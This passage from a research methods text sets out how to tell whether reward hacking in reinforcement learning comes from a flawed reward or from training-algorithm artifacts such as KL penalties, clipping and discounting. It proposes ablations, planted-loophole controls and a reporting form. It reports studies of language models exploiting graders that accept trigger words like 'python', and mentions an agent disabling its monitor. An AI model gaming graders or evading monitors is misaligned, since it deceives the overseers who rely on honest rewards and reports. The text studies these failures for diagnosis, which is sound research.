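Suppose a genuine solution to a programming task earns a reward of 1 and a shortcut earns 0.9. The starting model writes a genuine solution in 0.1% of attempts and takes the shortcut in 30%.

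| β | Genuine solution | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.84 |

At β = 0.05, the shortcut has the higher return, and the best policy would take it about 98% of the time. The written reward is still higher for the genuine solution, so the failure is an artifact of the algorithm. If both earned the same reward, the best policy would use them in the same proportions as the starting model.

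The intended-behaviour score therefore has to include the penalty. Authors can estimate P by sampling from the starting model. If none of 1,000 samples shows the intended behaviour, P is probably below 0.3%, and the penalty for always showing it is at least about 5.8β. They should also report the score without the penalty, because a strong penalty can hide a bad reward. A shortcut that gets more reward than a genuine solution may be absent while β is high and become common once someone removes the penalty.

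Code can subtract the KL penalty from the reward or add it to the loss, and with GRPO the choice can matter a great deal. Suppose all eight answers in a group are correct and differ only slightly in their penalties. If the penalty is in the loss, the reward advantages are all zero and the penalty pulls the policy only weakly toward the reference model. If the penalty is in the reward, dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies those slight differences, just as it magnifies a small format bonus, even when the penalty coefficient β is tiny.

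The formula for estimating the KL divergence matters too. For a token sampled from the current model, let r now be the reference probability divided by the current one. Two common estimators are

K1 = −log r and K3 = r − 1 − log r.

K1 and K3 both average to the KL divergence, but they can affect training differently. K1 works as intended when the code subtracts it from the reward. If the code differentiates K1 in the loss, its gradient is the gradient of the token's log-probability, which averages to zero over fresh samples, so the run has no KL penalty on average, whatever β the paper reports. The gradient of K3 in the loss is (1 − r) times the log-probability gradient. Its average is the gradient of the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference to the current model, which mainly penalises the model for losing behaviours the reference had.

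These estimators can also track how far the policy moves between updates, but they do not always change when training goes wrong. In one of the GRPO runs with vLLM, both stayed nearly flat for about 700 steps while the reward was already falling.

### What to put on record

Logging most of these quantities during training takes little extra compute. For each quantity, the last column of the table gives a result that would make it an unlikely cause of the failure.

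| Item | What to report | Unlikely cause if |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the data | Average and largest number of updates between generating an episode and learning from it | Both are zero |
| Updates per batch | The number, and which policy and program supply the weight's denominator | There is one update, on fresh data |
| Clip limits | Both limits, and the share of actions past each, split by the sign of the advantage | The shares stay near zero throughout training |
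| Weight caps | The cap, whether it applies to tokens or whole answers, whether the code reduces or discards larger weights, and the share affected | The share stays near zero throughout training |
| Generator mismatch | Software and number format of both programs, average and largest gap in log-probability, and effective sample size | The failure persists when the two programs match exactly |
| KL penalty | β, the estimator, its place in the reward or loss, the reference model, and any change of reference during training | The intended behaviour scores higher with the penalty included |

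## Running ablations of the estimator

A record of the settings narrows down the possible causes of a failure, but to show that one setting caused it, authors have to change that setting and train again. In an *estimator ablation*, they change one part of the *estimator*, the formula that turns sampled rewards into policy updates, and retrain with the same reward.

### The procedure

1. Before starting any runs, write down a rule that decides whether a trained agent shows the failure.
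2. Freeze the written reward, the environment, the starting model and the training prompts.
3. Change one component of the estimator.
4. Retune the learning rate for the changed version, and spend the same effort on the original.
5. Train both versions with new seeds.
6. Compare how often each version fails, both after the same number of training steps and at the same training return.

Authors should retune the learning rate for each ablation, because most changes to an estimator also change the size of its updates. For example, in a group with equal numbers of 0 and 1 rewards, dropping GRPO's division by the standard deviation cuts the advantages from ±1 to ±0.5. With plain gradient descent, the model then learns half as fast from that group, so the failure may appear later only because training is slower. Authors should pick the learning rate with the highest training return. If they picked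 the one with the fewest failures, the choice of learning rate could remove the failure and they could wrongly credit the ablation.

Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) found in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* that the settings that look best can also depend strongly on the seeds used for tuning. They recommend tuning on one set of seeds and reporting results on another. They repeated a random search over three settings five times on Pendulum, a simple balancing task. The resulting agents had an average penalty of 401 (lower is better) with a standard deviation of 363, so some searches found good settings and others found terrible ones. Searching over the learning rate alone gave an average of 89 with a standard deviation of 25. Each search used the equivalent of ten full training runs, which is practical in small environments.

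Papers need to compare versions of the estimator both at equal training steps and at equal return. If they compare only at equal steps, slow learning can look like a fix. Suppose an agent starts to exploit a loophole once its return reaches 0.7. After 1,000 steps, the original version has a return of 0.8 and exploits the loophole in most runs, while a noisier version has reached only 0.6 and never exploits it. The original did not exploit the loophole at 0.6 either, so the noisier version needs more training before anyone can tell whether it behaves differently. Comparing only at equal return is not enough either, because if the loophole earns more than any other behaviour, a version that avoids it can never match the original's final return.

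Swapping the whole algorithm is easier than changing one component, but the result is harder to interpret. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) trained two agents, A2C and Rainbow, on the same small environments. A2C is a policy-gradient method that learns from fresh episodes. Rainbow learns action values from stored experience and adds several extensions to DQN. If only one agent misbehaved in some environment, readers could not tell which difference was responsible.

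### What each change tests

The variance figures in this table assume independent noise at every step.

| Suspicion | Change | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GAE relies on a wrong critic or gives early steps too little credit | Use full returns (λ = 1) | For the first token of a 1,000-token answer, about 100 times the variance at λ = 0.95 |
| The discount makes the agent short-sighted | Raise γ | In a very long episode, going from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the variance of the return by about ten |
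| The code treats a time limit as a termination | Bootstrap at cut-offs | Little extra noise, but the target now depends on the critic |
| The data is stale | Make one update per fresh batch | No noise from importance weights, but four times as many episodes if the original made four updates per batch |
| Dividing by the standard deviation gives some prompts too much weight | Subtract only the group's average | Little extra noise, but a weaker signal from rare successes |

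Some of these changes affect more than one possible cause. Making only one update per fresh batch also disables PPO's clipping, so if the failure disappears, authors still have to return to several updates per batch and remove only the clipping. Wan and colleagues found that a higher discount factor can make the critic much worse, so a failure that persists at the higher value may have a new cause. Measuring the critic's error at both discount factors would show whether the critic got worse.

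An ablation can also correct an estimate of how much damage a bad reward does. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic graders, describes a study that randomly flipped rewards during training. The flips lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points, but the training setup had no clipping. When the researchers restored clipping in a short ablation, accuracy with flipped rewards rose by about 6 points, so the estimator may have caused part of the drop.

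### Two controls

The first control is to train the original algorithm on a repaired reward. If the new reward clearly favours the intended behaviour and the agent still fails, the algorithm is at least part of the cause. Success is less informative because, as the mug robot showed, a repair can work even if the old reward did not rank the failure first.

The second control is a planted misspecification. Authors add a loophole that they know earns more reward than the intended behaviour, then check whether each version of the estimator exploits it. A version that misses the planted loophole is a poor test of the reward because it might also miss a real one.

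The agent has to be able to find the planted loophole and gain from it. In Gupta and Joshi's experiments on arithmetic problems, the grader also accepted wrong answers that contained a trigger word. With "python" as the trigger, accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader. With "Certainly" as the opening word, accuracy stalled at 64.3%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it. Authors should therefore plant a loophole about as rare and as profitable as the failure they are studying.

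### Combining the score with the ablation

| Behaviour that earns more | Result of the ablation | What this supports |
|---|---|---|
| The failure, under the written reward | The failure persists | The reward is misspecified. If the versions have different biases, the any-optimiser claim also gains support |
| The failure, under the written reward | The failure vanishes, but the changed version exploits the planted loophole | The reward is misspecified, but the original estimator made this failure easier to learn |
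| The failure, under the written reward | The failure vanishes, and the changed version misses the planted loophole | The reward is misspecified, and the changed version may just be a weak optimiser |
| The intended behaviour under the written reward, but the failure under the training objective | The failure vanishes without the discount, limit, clipping or penalty that reverses the order | The failure is an artifact of that setting |
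| The intended behaviour, under both | The failure vanishes and the return rises | The failure is an artifact of the changed component |
| The intended behaviour, under both | The failure persists | The ranking claim is false, and the cause is probably another component or poor exploration |
| Neither, because they tie | Either result | The reward leaves the choice open, so the algorithm and the starting model decide it |
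| Unknown | Either result | Neither diagnosis |

The last row usually applies to papers that run an ablation without scoring the intended behaviour. If the failure persists, the reward may favour it, or both versions may share a fault. For example, the Swimmer agents swam poorly under many algorithms that shared a short-sighted discount factor. The eight algorithms that Nota and Thomas reviewed all omit the outer discount, so switching between them does not test the effect of that omission.

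If the failure vanishes, the reward may still be flawed. A noisy estimator can keep an agent from finding a loophole that earns more than the intended behaviour, and a stronger optimiser would find it later. The return helps to show whether such a loophole exists. In Jueng's gridworld with the pit at +5, an agent that stops falling into the pit and reaches the goal raises its undiscounted return from 4.7 to 9.3. With the pit at +20, an agent that reaches the goal gets 9.3 instead of the 19.7 it would get by falling into the pit, so it avoids the pit only because it optimises badly.

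### The same loophole under different optimisers

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) tests whether a result about reward hacking holds under several training methods. The experiments trained a very small transformer to multiply two numbers between 2 and 9, which gives 64 prompts. The grader gave a reward of 1 for the correct answer and for one planted wrong answer per prompt. In some runs each prompt had its own wrong answer, and in others, several prompts or all 64 shared one. The grader's error rate and the rewards were the same in every run.

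The *hack fraction* is the share of rewarded answers that are wrong, averaged over prompts. It was about 13% before training. With exact gradients and Adam, a common optimiser, it ended at 2.5% when each prompt had its own wrong answer and at 16.0% when all prompts shared one. With plain gradient descent (SGD), the corresponding figures were 5.1% and 100%. With GRPO on sampled answers, the hack fraction fell by 10.3 percentage points when each prompt had its own wrong answer and rose by 66.3 points when all prompts shared one. Each figure is an average over ten seeds.

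The increase with sharing was therefore consistent, but its size varied. Under Adam, the ten runs with a fully shared wrong answer ended with hack fractions between 2% and 56%, and their average was not clearly different from the starting value. With triple the learning rate, the hack fraction rose in every run, by an average of 60 points. A researcher who tried only the lower rate might have concluded that training does not increase hacking.

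When each prompt had its own wrong answer, training without a KL penalty reduced the hack fraction by 10.4 points. With a penalty coefficient of 0.3, the hack fraction did not change, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

Hacking increased with the number of prompts that shared the same wrong answer in 10 of the 11 combinations of training method and learning rate. The exception used a learning rate so high that training diverged. All of these methods trained one network on every prompt, so these results alone don't show whether the reward or the common network caused the increase. When Li and colleagues gave each prompt its own copy of the network, the effect almost disappeared. Each doubling of the number of prompts raised the hack fraction by 0.2 points with separate copies, compared with 2.1 points with one network.

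This happens because prompts influence one another through the network's shared parameters. Training on a prompt where a wrong answer is accepted makes that answer more likely on other prompts, and training on one where it is rejected makes it less likely. Changing the optimiser does not remove this influence.

Li and colleagues also tried two repairs to a grader that accepted two wrong answers per prompt, one shared by all prompts and one specific to each. The first repair made the grader reject the shared answer and the second made it reject the specific ones, so each corrected the same number of errors. Accuracy was 98.7% after the first repair and 90.9% after the second. At the higher learning rate, the gap was 38 points. The result of a repaired-reward control can therefore depend on which errors authors repair and on the learning rate.

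The experiment is much simpler than ordinary language-model training. The network has about 100,000 parameters, its answers are two digits long, and it learned the wrong answers from supervised examples instead of discovering them. Li and colleagues offer their explanation for conflicting results in larger models only as a hypothesis.

### Random rewards that raise accuracy

Random rewards are a useful test of the algorithm because every policy has the same expected return when a coin flip decides each answer's reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO with random rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%, compared with a rise of 29.1 points with true rewards. Random rewards rarely helped Llama or OLMo models.

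#### Clipping

Shao and colleagues suspect that GRPO's clipping biases training even when rewards are random. With random rewards, updates that raise a token's probability and updates that lower it cancel on average, but clipping removes some of them. Suppose the limits on the importance weight are 0.8 and 1.2. A token that starts with a probability of 90% can't reach the upper limit, which would be 108%, but it can fall below the lower limit of 72%. Clipping can therefore only remove updates that would lower its probability further. On average, this favours tokens that the model already prefers.

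The model wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, without running it, in 65% of answers before training and about 96% after. Before training, answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. If those accuracies had stayed the same, the extra code would have raised overall accuracy by only about 10 percentage points, roughly half of the actual gain.

To test the explanation, Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways. One version switched it off in the code, and the other two changed the batch sizes so that each batch gave only one update. None improved robustly over 650 steps, but unclipped runs with other seeds sometimes improved and sometimes got worse. Only the first version isolates clipping, because changing the batch sizes also changes how much data each update uses or how often the model updates.

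Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared four algorithms on a Qwen mathematics model of the same size. Two of them, RLOO and REBEL, don't use clipping or divide by the standard deviation. Their performance stayed flat with random rewards and improved with true ones, which shows that they could learn. The performance of PPO and GRPO changed considerably with random rewards, but GRPO improved with one seed and got worse with another. In a separate test of two equally good options, GRPO shifted the model toward the option that already had the higher probability. These results are evidence of a bias in the algorithm, but they don't show that the bias reliably improves mathematical performance.

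#### Model strength

Chen and colleagues repeated the clipping ablation on the same model and got nearly the opposite result. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that its contribution to the training objective was at least 17 times smaller than the unclipped part's. That calculation does not rule clipping out, because it compares average sizes. With random rewards, the unclipped part averages to zero, while a small push in a constant direction adds up over many updates.

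They propose instead that random rewards help models that are already strong. Their evidence includes a distilled Llama model, trained to imitate a stronger one. Without clipping, its accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, although training later collapsed. It also improved with clipping. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains. *Mirage or Method?* similarly reports that such surprising results depend on how well the model could already do the task, measured by whether at least one of several attempts succeeds.

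Chen and colleagues' theory explains less than the experiments do. They show that random rewards damage the learning signal less when most answers in a group are correct. But random rewards give no push toward correct answers on average, however many there are, and the damage shrinks only because a true reward would also have given a weaker signal. The theory may explain why strong models have steadier results, but not why their accuracy rises.

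#### Contamination

The model may also have seen the test problems before. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed the problem word for word 54.6% of the time and gave the right answer 53.6% of the time. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, the Qwen model's were 0% and 2%.

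Wu and colleagues then trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems. True rewards improved its accuracy steadily, but random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. They conclude that random rewards help the model recall memorised answers, and that mathematical ability does not explain the gains. Results on AIME competition problems fit this account. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 problems. On the 2025 problems, which are newer than the models' training data, the gains from rewards other than the true one ranged from −0.4 to 4.5 points.

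The arithmetic experiment does not separate memory from model strength, because long calculations differ from competition problems in other ways besides being new. If the model is weak at long calculations, Chen and colleagues would also expect no gain. Memorised problems may not explain every gain. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) names Minerva Math as one of the two benchmarks whose scores changed most under uninformative or wrong rewards. But when Wu and colleagues gave the Qwen model 60% of each Minerva problem, it completed only 0.4% of the problems word for word.

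#### Why the question is still open

Some of the 21.4 points may come from a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B does much better without the standard chat template, the fixed text that marks a conversation's turns. They also found that much of the apparent gain from training only brings the model back to that level. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model given a better prompt.

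The two clipping ablations also used different training software and prompts. The prompts could matter because Shao and colleagues found that even meaningless placeholder text could greatly improve the untrained model's score. Using the distilled Llama model doesn't rule out contamination either, since according to Chen and colleagues, both its base model and the model it was distilled from show signs of having been trained on MATH-500.

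The three explanations are compatible. Clipping could strengthen existing habits, while memory and ability determine whether those habits produce correct answers. A decisive experiment would vary clipping, exposure to the test problems and starting accuracy separately, with many seeds and a well-chosen prompt. Shao and colleagues still hold their explanation. The February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* describes the clipping bias in its abstract, whereas the original left the exact mechanism to future work.

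Another control is to train with random rewards. If a failure becomes more common on average over many seeds, the algorithm and starting model are enough to produce it. A single run proves little, because random rewards can change the policy by chance even when the estimator is unbiased.

### How many runs are enough

If a failure appears in none of five runs, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its true rate is still 45%. This bound is the rate p at which (1 − p)⁵ = 0.05.

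Comparing two versions is harder. If the original fails in three of five runs and the changed version fails in none of five, Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives p = 0.17. If the original fails in four runs instead, p = 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The last two columns of the table show how often the test would detect a change that removes the failure completely.

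| Runs per version | Highest plausible rate if none fail | Failures needed against none for p < 0.05 | Detected if the original fails 50% of the time | Detected if it fails 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 4 | 19% | 74% |
| 10 | 26% | 5 | 62% | 99% |
| 20 | 14% | 5 | 99% | over 99% |

Five runs per version are therefore enough only when nearly every run fails. Ten are reasonable for a failure that appears in most runs, and a failure that appears in about half needs closer to 20. Intermediate rates do occur. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which 5 of 10 seeds collapsed when a model trained against an automatic judge.

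Testing several components requires more runs. The Bonferroni correction for five ablations lowers the significance threshold from 5% to 1%. With five runs per version, a difference would be significant only if every run of one version failed and no run of the other did (p = 0.008).

Thousands of answers from one model do not replace independent runs, because they all depend on the same training seed. If every trained model fails sometimes, authors should calculate a failure rate for each run and compare those rates, for example with Welch's test. They should also report the rate for every run, because an average of 50% could mean that all models fail half the time or that half of them always fail.

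### When full runs cost too much

A smaller model can make repeated runs affordable, but authors first have to check that it shows the same failure. With random rewards, Shao and colleagues saw Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improve later than the 7-billion-parameter version, so a short experiment on the smaller model could have missed the effect. Even if both models show the same failure, the cause may differ, and at least one ablation on the full-size model would show whether the result holds there.

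Authors can also branch from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model partway through training. If the failure appears around step 800 of a 1,000-step run, ten branches from step 700 take 3,000 steps, while ten full runs take 10,000. Half the branches can use the original estimator and half the changed one, all starting from the same saved optimiser state. If the failure appears in both groups, the original estimator may still have caused it, because the first 700 steps used that estimator and may have made the failure almost inevitable. Authors should therefore branch from an earlier point as well. They should also use more than one original run if they can, because branches from one checkpoint share its history and are not independent repeats of the whole training.

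The test that needs the least compute compares estimators on stored data, without any training. Authors save batches that contain both the failure and the intended behaviour, calculate the update each estimator would make, and check how it would change the probability of each behaviour. If the original update favours the failure, but changing one component of the estimator makes the update favour the intended behaviour, that component is a likely cause. Authors should average over many batches, because individual updates are noisy, and include batches from several stages of training, because the direction of the update can change. In the theory that Li and colleagues use, training can make a shared wrong answer more likely at first and less likely later, as the model earns reward on more prompts.

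## A reporting form, and what existing checklists already ask

Authors who run these tests still have to report them, and existing checklists would not prompt them to report most of the results. One influential checklist followed a frustrating attempt to repeat work in reinforcement learning, which Joelle Pineau recounts in Meta AI's *How the AI community can get serious about reproducibility*. Her students at McGill University tried to improve another laboratory's method. After reading the code and writing to its authors, they found they needed some "creative manipulations" to get near the published results.

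Pineau then helped introduce a checklist for machine-learning papers in general. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required authors to fill it in for its 2019 meeting. NeurIPS (2021) later introduced a broader checklist, which takes some of its wording from the earlier one.

### Five instruments compared

McGill University's *The Machine Learning Reproducibility Checklist* (2020) revises the form that NeurIPS used in 2019. The current NeurIPS checklist has 16 questions, and the conference rejects papers that leave it out. Eimer and colleagues wrote a 17-item checklist for tuning hyperparameters. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) gives advice on running experiments. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that the designers of a deployed system update as they learn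 how it behaves.

Patterson and colleagues wrote a long guide rather than a form, so a dash in their column means that the topic was left out of the comparison, not that the guide omits it.

| Topic | McGill University | NeurIPS, 2026 | Eimer and colleagues | Patterson and colleagues | Gilbert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters | Ranges, selection method, final values | Values and how authors chose them | Search ranges, tuning budget, final values | How to choose ranges and when to widen them | Partly: key details of the algorithm and influential "engineering tricks" |
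| Seeds | Number of training and evaluation runs | Error bars and the source of variation | Lists of tuning seeds and test seeds | Repeated independent runs | No |
| Code | Training and evaluation code, if authors share code | Encouraged, not required | Yes, including the tuning code | – | Whether it is public |
| Discount factor | Not by name | Not by name | Not by name | Yes | Partly: the planning horizon |
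| Termination rules | No | No | No | Yes, as a design choice | No |
| Score of the intended behaviour | No | No | No | – | No, but there is a question about known reward hacking |
| Estimator ablation | No | No | No | Partly: how to test a change to a baseline | Partly: other algorithms tried, and the effects of other specifications |

A request for all hyperparameters should cover the discount factor, if authors consider it a hyperparameter. They are less likely to list a termination rule, which is often a default in a library they did not write. The episode limit that distinguished three PPO implementations in the study by Hundal and colleagues was such a default.

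If a task has no discounting and the algorithm adds it, Patterson and colleagues treat the discount factor as a hyperparameter of the algorithm and recommend measuring performance without it. Skalse and colleagues instead treat the discount factor as part of the environment. A failure that earns a higher return only with discounting is an artifact under the first view, but can make the reward hackable under the second. Reporting both discounted and undiscounted returns lets readers apply either view.

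Gilbert and colleagues come closest to asking about causes. They ask designers to describe known cases of reward hacking in the same field and how the new system avoids them. But they never ask for the evidence behind a diagnosis, so designers could answer fully and still repeat someone else's mistaken one.

If a paper blames the reward without scoring the intended behaviour, a reviewer could object by citing the first question on the NeurIPS checklist, which is about whether a paper's claims match its results. That question is probably the best existing basis for the objection.

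### Reproducible results with the wrong explanation

In *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020) call a result *reproducible* if repeating the experiment with the same data and tools gives the same outcome. They call it *robust* if it still holds under a different analysis of the same data, such as a new implementation of the algorithm.

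A paper can be fully reproducible and still blame the wrong cause, because rerunning the experiment also reproduces the artifact. Anyone who reran Jueng's gridworld with the pit at +5 would probably see the agents end in a pit again, and could make the same mistake of calling it reward hacking. An estimator ablation is closer to a robustness test.

A reporting form is still useful when code is released, though some researchers would call it unnecessary. Code lets readers look up a setting that the paper omits, and Pineau and colleagues point out that checking a result is much easier with the original code, even if the code contains mistakes. But the 2019 NeurIPS policy accepted a reimplementation in place of the code that produced the results, as well as code that could not run without unreleased parts. A reimplementation with a different default episode limit might not show the failure at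 all.

Code also helps only if someone reads it. In the survey of reviewers at that conference, Pineau and colleagues counted 5,298 answers saying code was available, 2,255 saying the reviewer had looked at it, and 1,315 saying it had helped. Even a careful reader of the code needs logs or a new run to find out how wrong the critic was during training or how often the agent reached the goal.

### Do checklists change what authors report?

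The main evidence from machine learning comes from the same conference, NeurIPS. Pineau and colleagues report that the share of accepted papers with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019. This comparison has no control group, and NeurIPS introduced the checklist together with a code policy and a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce accepted papers. ICML, another large conference, reached 67% in 2019 with a code policy, a year before it adapted the checklist. The code policy may therefore explain most of the rise at NeurIPS.

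Thirty-four percent of reviewers said the checklist answers helped them evaluate a paper. Papers with many "yes" answers were also more likely to be accepted, but their topics or reviewers' expectations could explain that. Pineau and colleagues report no conclusive evidence that the checklist affected the quality of papers.

Their figures also partly support the complaint that authors just tick boxes. Authors answered that error bars did not apply to 36% of submissions, although only 9% of submissions were mainly about theory. About 40% of authors said they had supplied code with the first submission, and at least one reviewer confirmed this for 71.5% of those papers. For the other 28.5%, some authors may have answered wrongly, or their reviewers may have missed the code.

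Medicine has used such checklists for longer. Pineau and colleagues cite a systematic review of CONSORT, a reporting guideline for randomised trials, as evidence that it made reports more complete on 22 items. This supports asking authors for more information, but it does not show that they would diagnose failures better, because a complete report can still contain a wrong conclusion.

Missing information seems to make machine learning papers harder to replicate. Pineau and colleagues describe an attempt to replicate 255 papers, which succeeded for 63.5% of them. The rate was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they did not reply. Part of this gap may be because authors who trust their results are more willing to help.

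### A proposed form

The fifteen items below are a new proposal, and nobody has tested whether they improve papers. Authors answer them with numbers and short statements instead of "yes" or "no", to make box-ticking harder. Authors could still make up a number, but a reviewer can compare it with the logs or with other answers on the form. The sample answers come from different imaginary papers.

#### Settings to write down

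These items require no new runs if the authors kept their configuration files and training logs.

| Item | Question | Adequate answer | Inadequate answer | Helps exclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Written reward | What is every term of the reward, including any value assigned after an episode ends? | The full formula, with "0 after a true end" | "We reward task completion" | A hidden bonus or penalty |
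| 2. Discounting | What are γ and λ, and does the update include the outer discount? | "γ = 0.99, λ = 0.95 for policy and critic, no outer discount; evaluation undiscounted" | "Standard PPO settings" | Short-sightedness |
| 3. Episode ends | What is the limit, how does the code treat it, and how many episodes reach it? | "1,000 steps, for convenience only; the code bootstraps there; 3% of episodes reached it early in training and 60% late" | "Episodes last up to 1,000 steps" | A cut-off treated as a failure, or a goal out of reach |
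| 4. Transformations | What does the code do to rewards and advantages, and in what order? | "Divide by a running measure of returns, then clip to ±10; normalise advantages in each batch" | "We normalise rewards" | Clipping or shifting that changes the best behaviour |
| 5. Policy update | How old is the data, how often does the policy reuse it, and what limits the weights? | "Fresh data, four updates per batch, limits of 0.8 and 1.2, at most 2% of actions past either" | "We use clipping" | Stale data and clipping bias |
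| 6. Penalties | What else is in the objective, and what is the reference model? | "KL penalty with β = 0.01, K3 in the loss, fixed starting model; no entropy bonus" | "A small KL penalty" | A pull toward the starting model's habits |
| 7. Runs | How many runs failed, and did the authors leave any out? | "Six of ten, seeds 0–9, none left out; five other seeds for tuning; library versions attached" | "We show a typical run" | A lucky seed or selective reporting |

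The form does not replace a complete list of hyperparameters, so authors should also attach the whole configuration file if they can. When Eimer and colleagues varied individual settings across several algorithms and environments, the worst value performed within one standard deviation of the best in only 7 of 126 cases.

Companies may object that these items expose trade secrets. NeurIPS lets authors withhold proprietary code, but says other researchers should have some way to reproduce or verify results from closed models. Pineau and colleagues found that in 2019, industry authors often held back their code at submission, but most reported supplying it by the final version. Some of the reluctance may therefore be about timing.

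Most answers in this group also consist of a few numbers, which reveal much less than a codebase. Reward values are more sensitive. A company that will not publish them could instead publish the returns of the failure and the intended behaviour, both multiplied by the same undisclosed positive number, which preserves their order and ratio. Readers would still have to trust the company or an outside auditor, and the paper should say so.

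#### Scores that take a few evaluation runs

| Item | Question | Adequate answer | Inadequate answer | Helps exclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8. Intended behaviour | What do the intended behaviour and the failure earn under the written reward? | "Intended 9.3, failure 4.7 undiscounted; 6.4 and 4.0 at the training discount; same starting state, no randomness" | "The agent earned high reward without doing the task" | A failed search mistaken for a bad reward |
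| 9. Training objective | Does the order change after any transformation, limit or penalty? | Both returns after every step, with "clipping to ±1 reverses the order" | Returns under the written reward only | A setting that favours the failure |
| 10. Advantage error | How wrong are the advantage estimates on each behaviour? | "Early in training, the critic predicted 3 too little on the intended path and was within 0.2 on the failure" | "The critic's loss converged" | A biased critic |
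| 11. Exploration | How often did the agent try the intended behaviour? | "In 2 of 40,000 episodes, both in the first tenth of training" | "The agent explored enough" | Too little experience of the intended behaviour |

Item 8 is the most important. Most authors who can describe the task precisely enough to say that the agent failed can also fill in this item, but other researchers can rarely do so from the paper alone, as Knox and colleagues found with driving papers. For GRPO, authors can answer item 10 with the average advantage of each behaviour in groups that contain both. They can often answer item 11 from their training logs. For a language model, authors should also report how often the starting model showed the intended behaviour.

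#### Ablations that need retraining

| Item | Question | Adequate answer | Inadequate answer | Helps exclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12. Estimator ablation | Does the failure persist when one suspected component changes? | "With λ = 1 and a retuned learning rate, 9 of 10 runs failed, against 8 of 10 before, at equal steps and at equal return" | "It also fails with a different algorithm" | The component that changed |
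| 13. Planted loophole | Can each version find a loophole that certainly pays? | "Both versions exploited one of similar rarity in 10 of 10 runs" | No control | A weak optimiser mistaken for a cure |
| 14. Repaired reward | Does a new reward remove the failure when everything else stays fixed? | "0 of 10 runs failed, against 8 of 10 before" | A new reward tested with new settings | A fault that persists under a sound reward |
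| 15. Other optimisers | Does the failure persist or grow as different algorithms earn more? | "Three algorithms with different estimators, ten runs each; failures rose with return in all three" | "It also happens in a second PPO library" | A bias that similar algorithms share |

"Equal steps" in item 12 should mean environment steps, not episodes. Patterson and colleagues give the example of one agent that explores for 9,999 steps in its first episode and another that reaches the goal in 100 steps. If the two are compared at the second episode, the first seems to have learned much faster, but it has had about a hundred times as much experience.

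The compute this group requires depends mainly on the size of the model. With ten runs for each condition, the original and changed estimators take 20 runs, the planted loophole another 20, the repaired reward 10, and two further algorithms 20, for a total of 70 full runs before any tuning. This is reasonable for small environments. Eimer and colleagues report that one published algorithm for simple video games had a tuning budget of 810 runs.

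Most groups could not do 70 runs with a large language model. NeurIPS already lets authors omit error bars that would take too much computing, and the same excuse is reasonable here. Reviewers can judge whether it is plausible, because NeurIPS also asks how much computing each run took and whether the whole project used more than the reported experiments. Authors who skip the ablations can still answer the first eleven items, which are enough to test the ranking claim. If they record their settings, others can run the ablations later. Pineau and colleagues note that other groups reproduced AlphaGo and BERT within months of their release, although both needed a great deal of computing.

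### Matching the claim to the evidence

Authors can leave items blank, provided that they claim less. The table gives the strongest conclusion that each set of answers supports.

| Items completed | Result | Strongest claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | Any | The failure occurs at this rate under these settings |
| 1–11 | The failure earns more under the written reward | The reward ranks this failure above the intended behaviour |
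| 1–11 | The failure earns more only under the training objective | A named setting favours the failure, and the written reward does not |
| 1–11 | The intended behaviour earns more under both | The reward does not rank the failure first, and the estimator or poor exploration is the likely cause |
| 1–7 and 14 | The repaired reward removes the failure | A different reward prevents the failure in this setup |
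| 1–15 | The failure earns more, persists in every version that finds the planted loophole, and grows with return | Competent optimisers of this reward tend to produce the failure |

The last row still does not support a claim about "any competent optimiser", because authors can test only a few. In a small environment, they can replace item 15 with exact planning, which can support that claim.

Reviewers should treat a blank item as they would a limitation that a paper admits, which NeurIPS tells them not to penalise. If they reject papers for blank items, authors will have a reason to fill those items with weak answers. If item 8 is blank, reviewers should ask for a weaker claim in the abstract.

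Some safety researchers will reply that a dangerous failure matters whatever caused it. An agent that disables its monitor is a problem even if a badly chosen discount factor was responsible, and a reporting form that delayed the warning would do harm. Patterson and colleagues draw a useful distinction between demonstrations, which show what a system can do, and scientific studies, which test an explanation while controlling for other causes. They value both but warn against confusing them.

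A demonstration of a failure can be worth publishing with one run and no diagnosis. Patterson and colleagues compare a single trained agent to one rat in a maze and the algorithm that produced it to the rat's subspecies, so one run shows what one agent did but is weak evidence of how often others would do it. A paper claiming only that the agent disabled its monitor in six of ten runs needs to report just the first seven items, but if it also claims that the agent did so because the reward favoured it, it needs to report the scores too.

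## Applying the form to published papers

The four papers below were not written with this form in mind. A paper that omits an item may still reach the right conclusion, but readers cannot yet rule out another cause.

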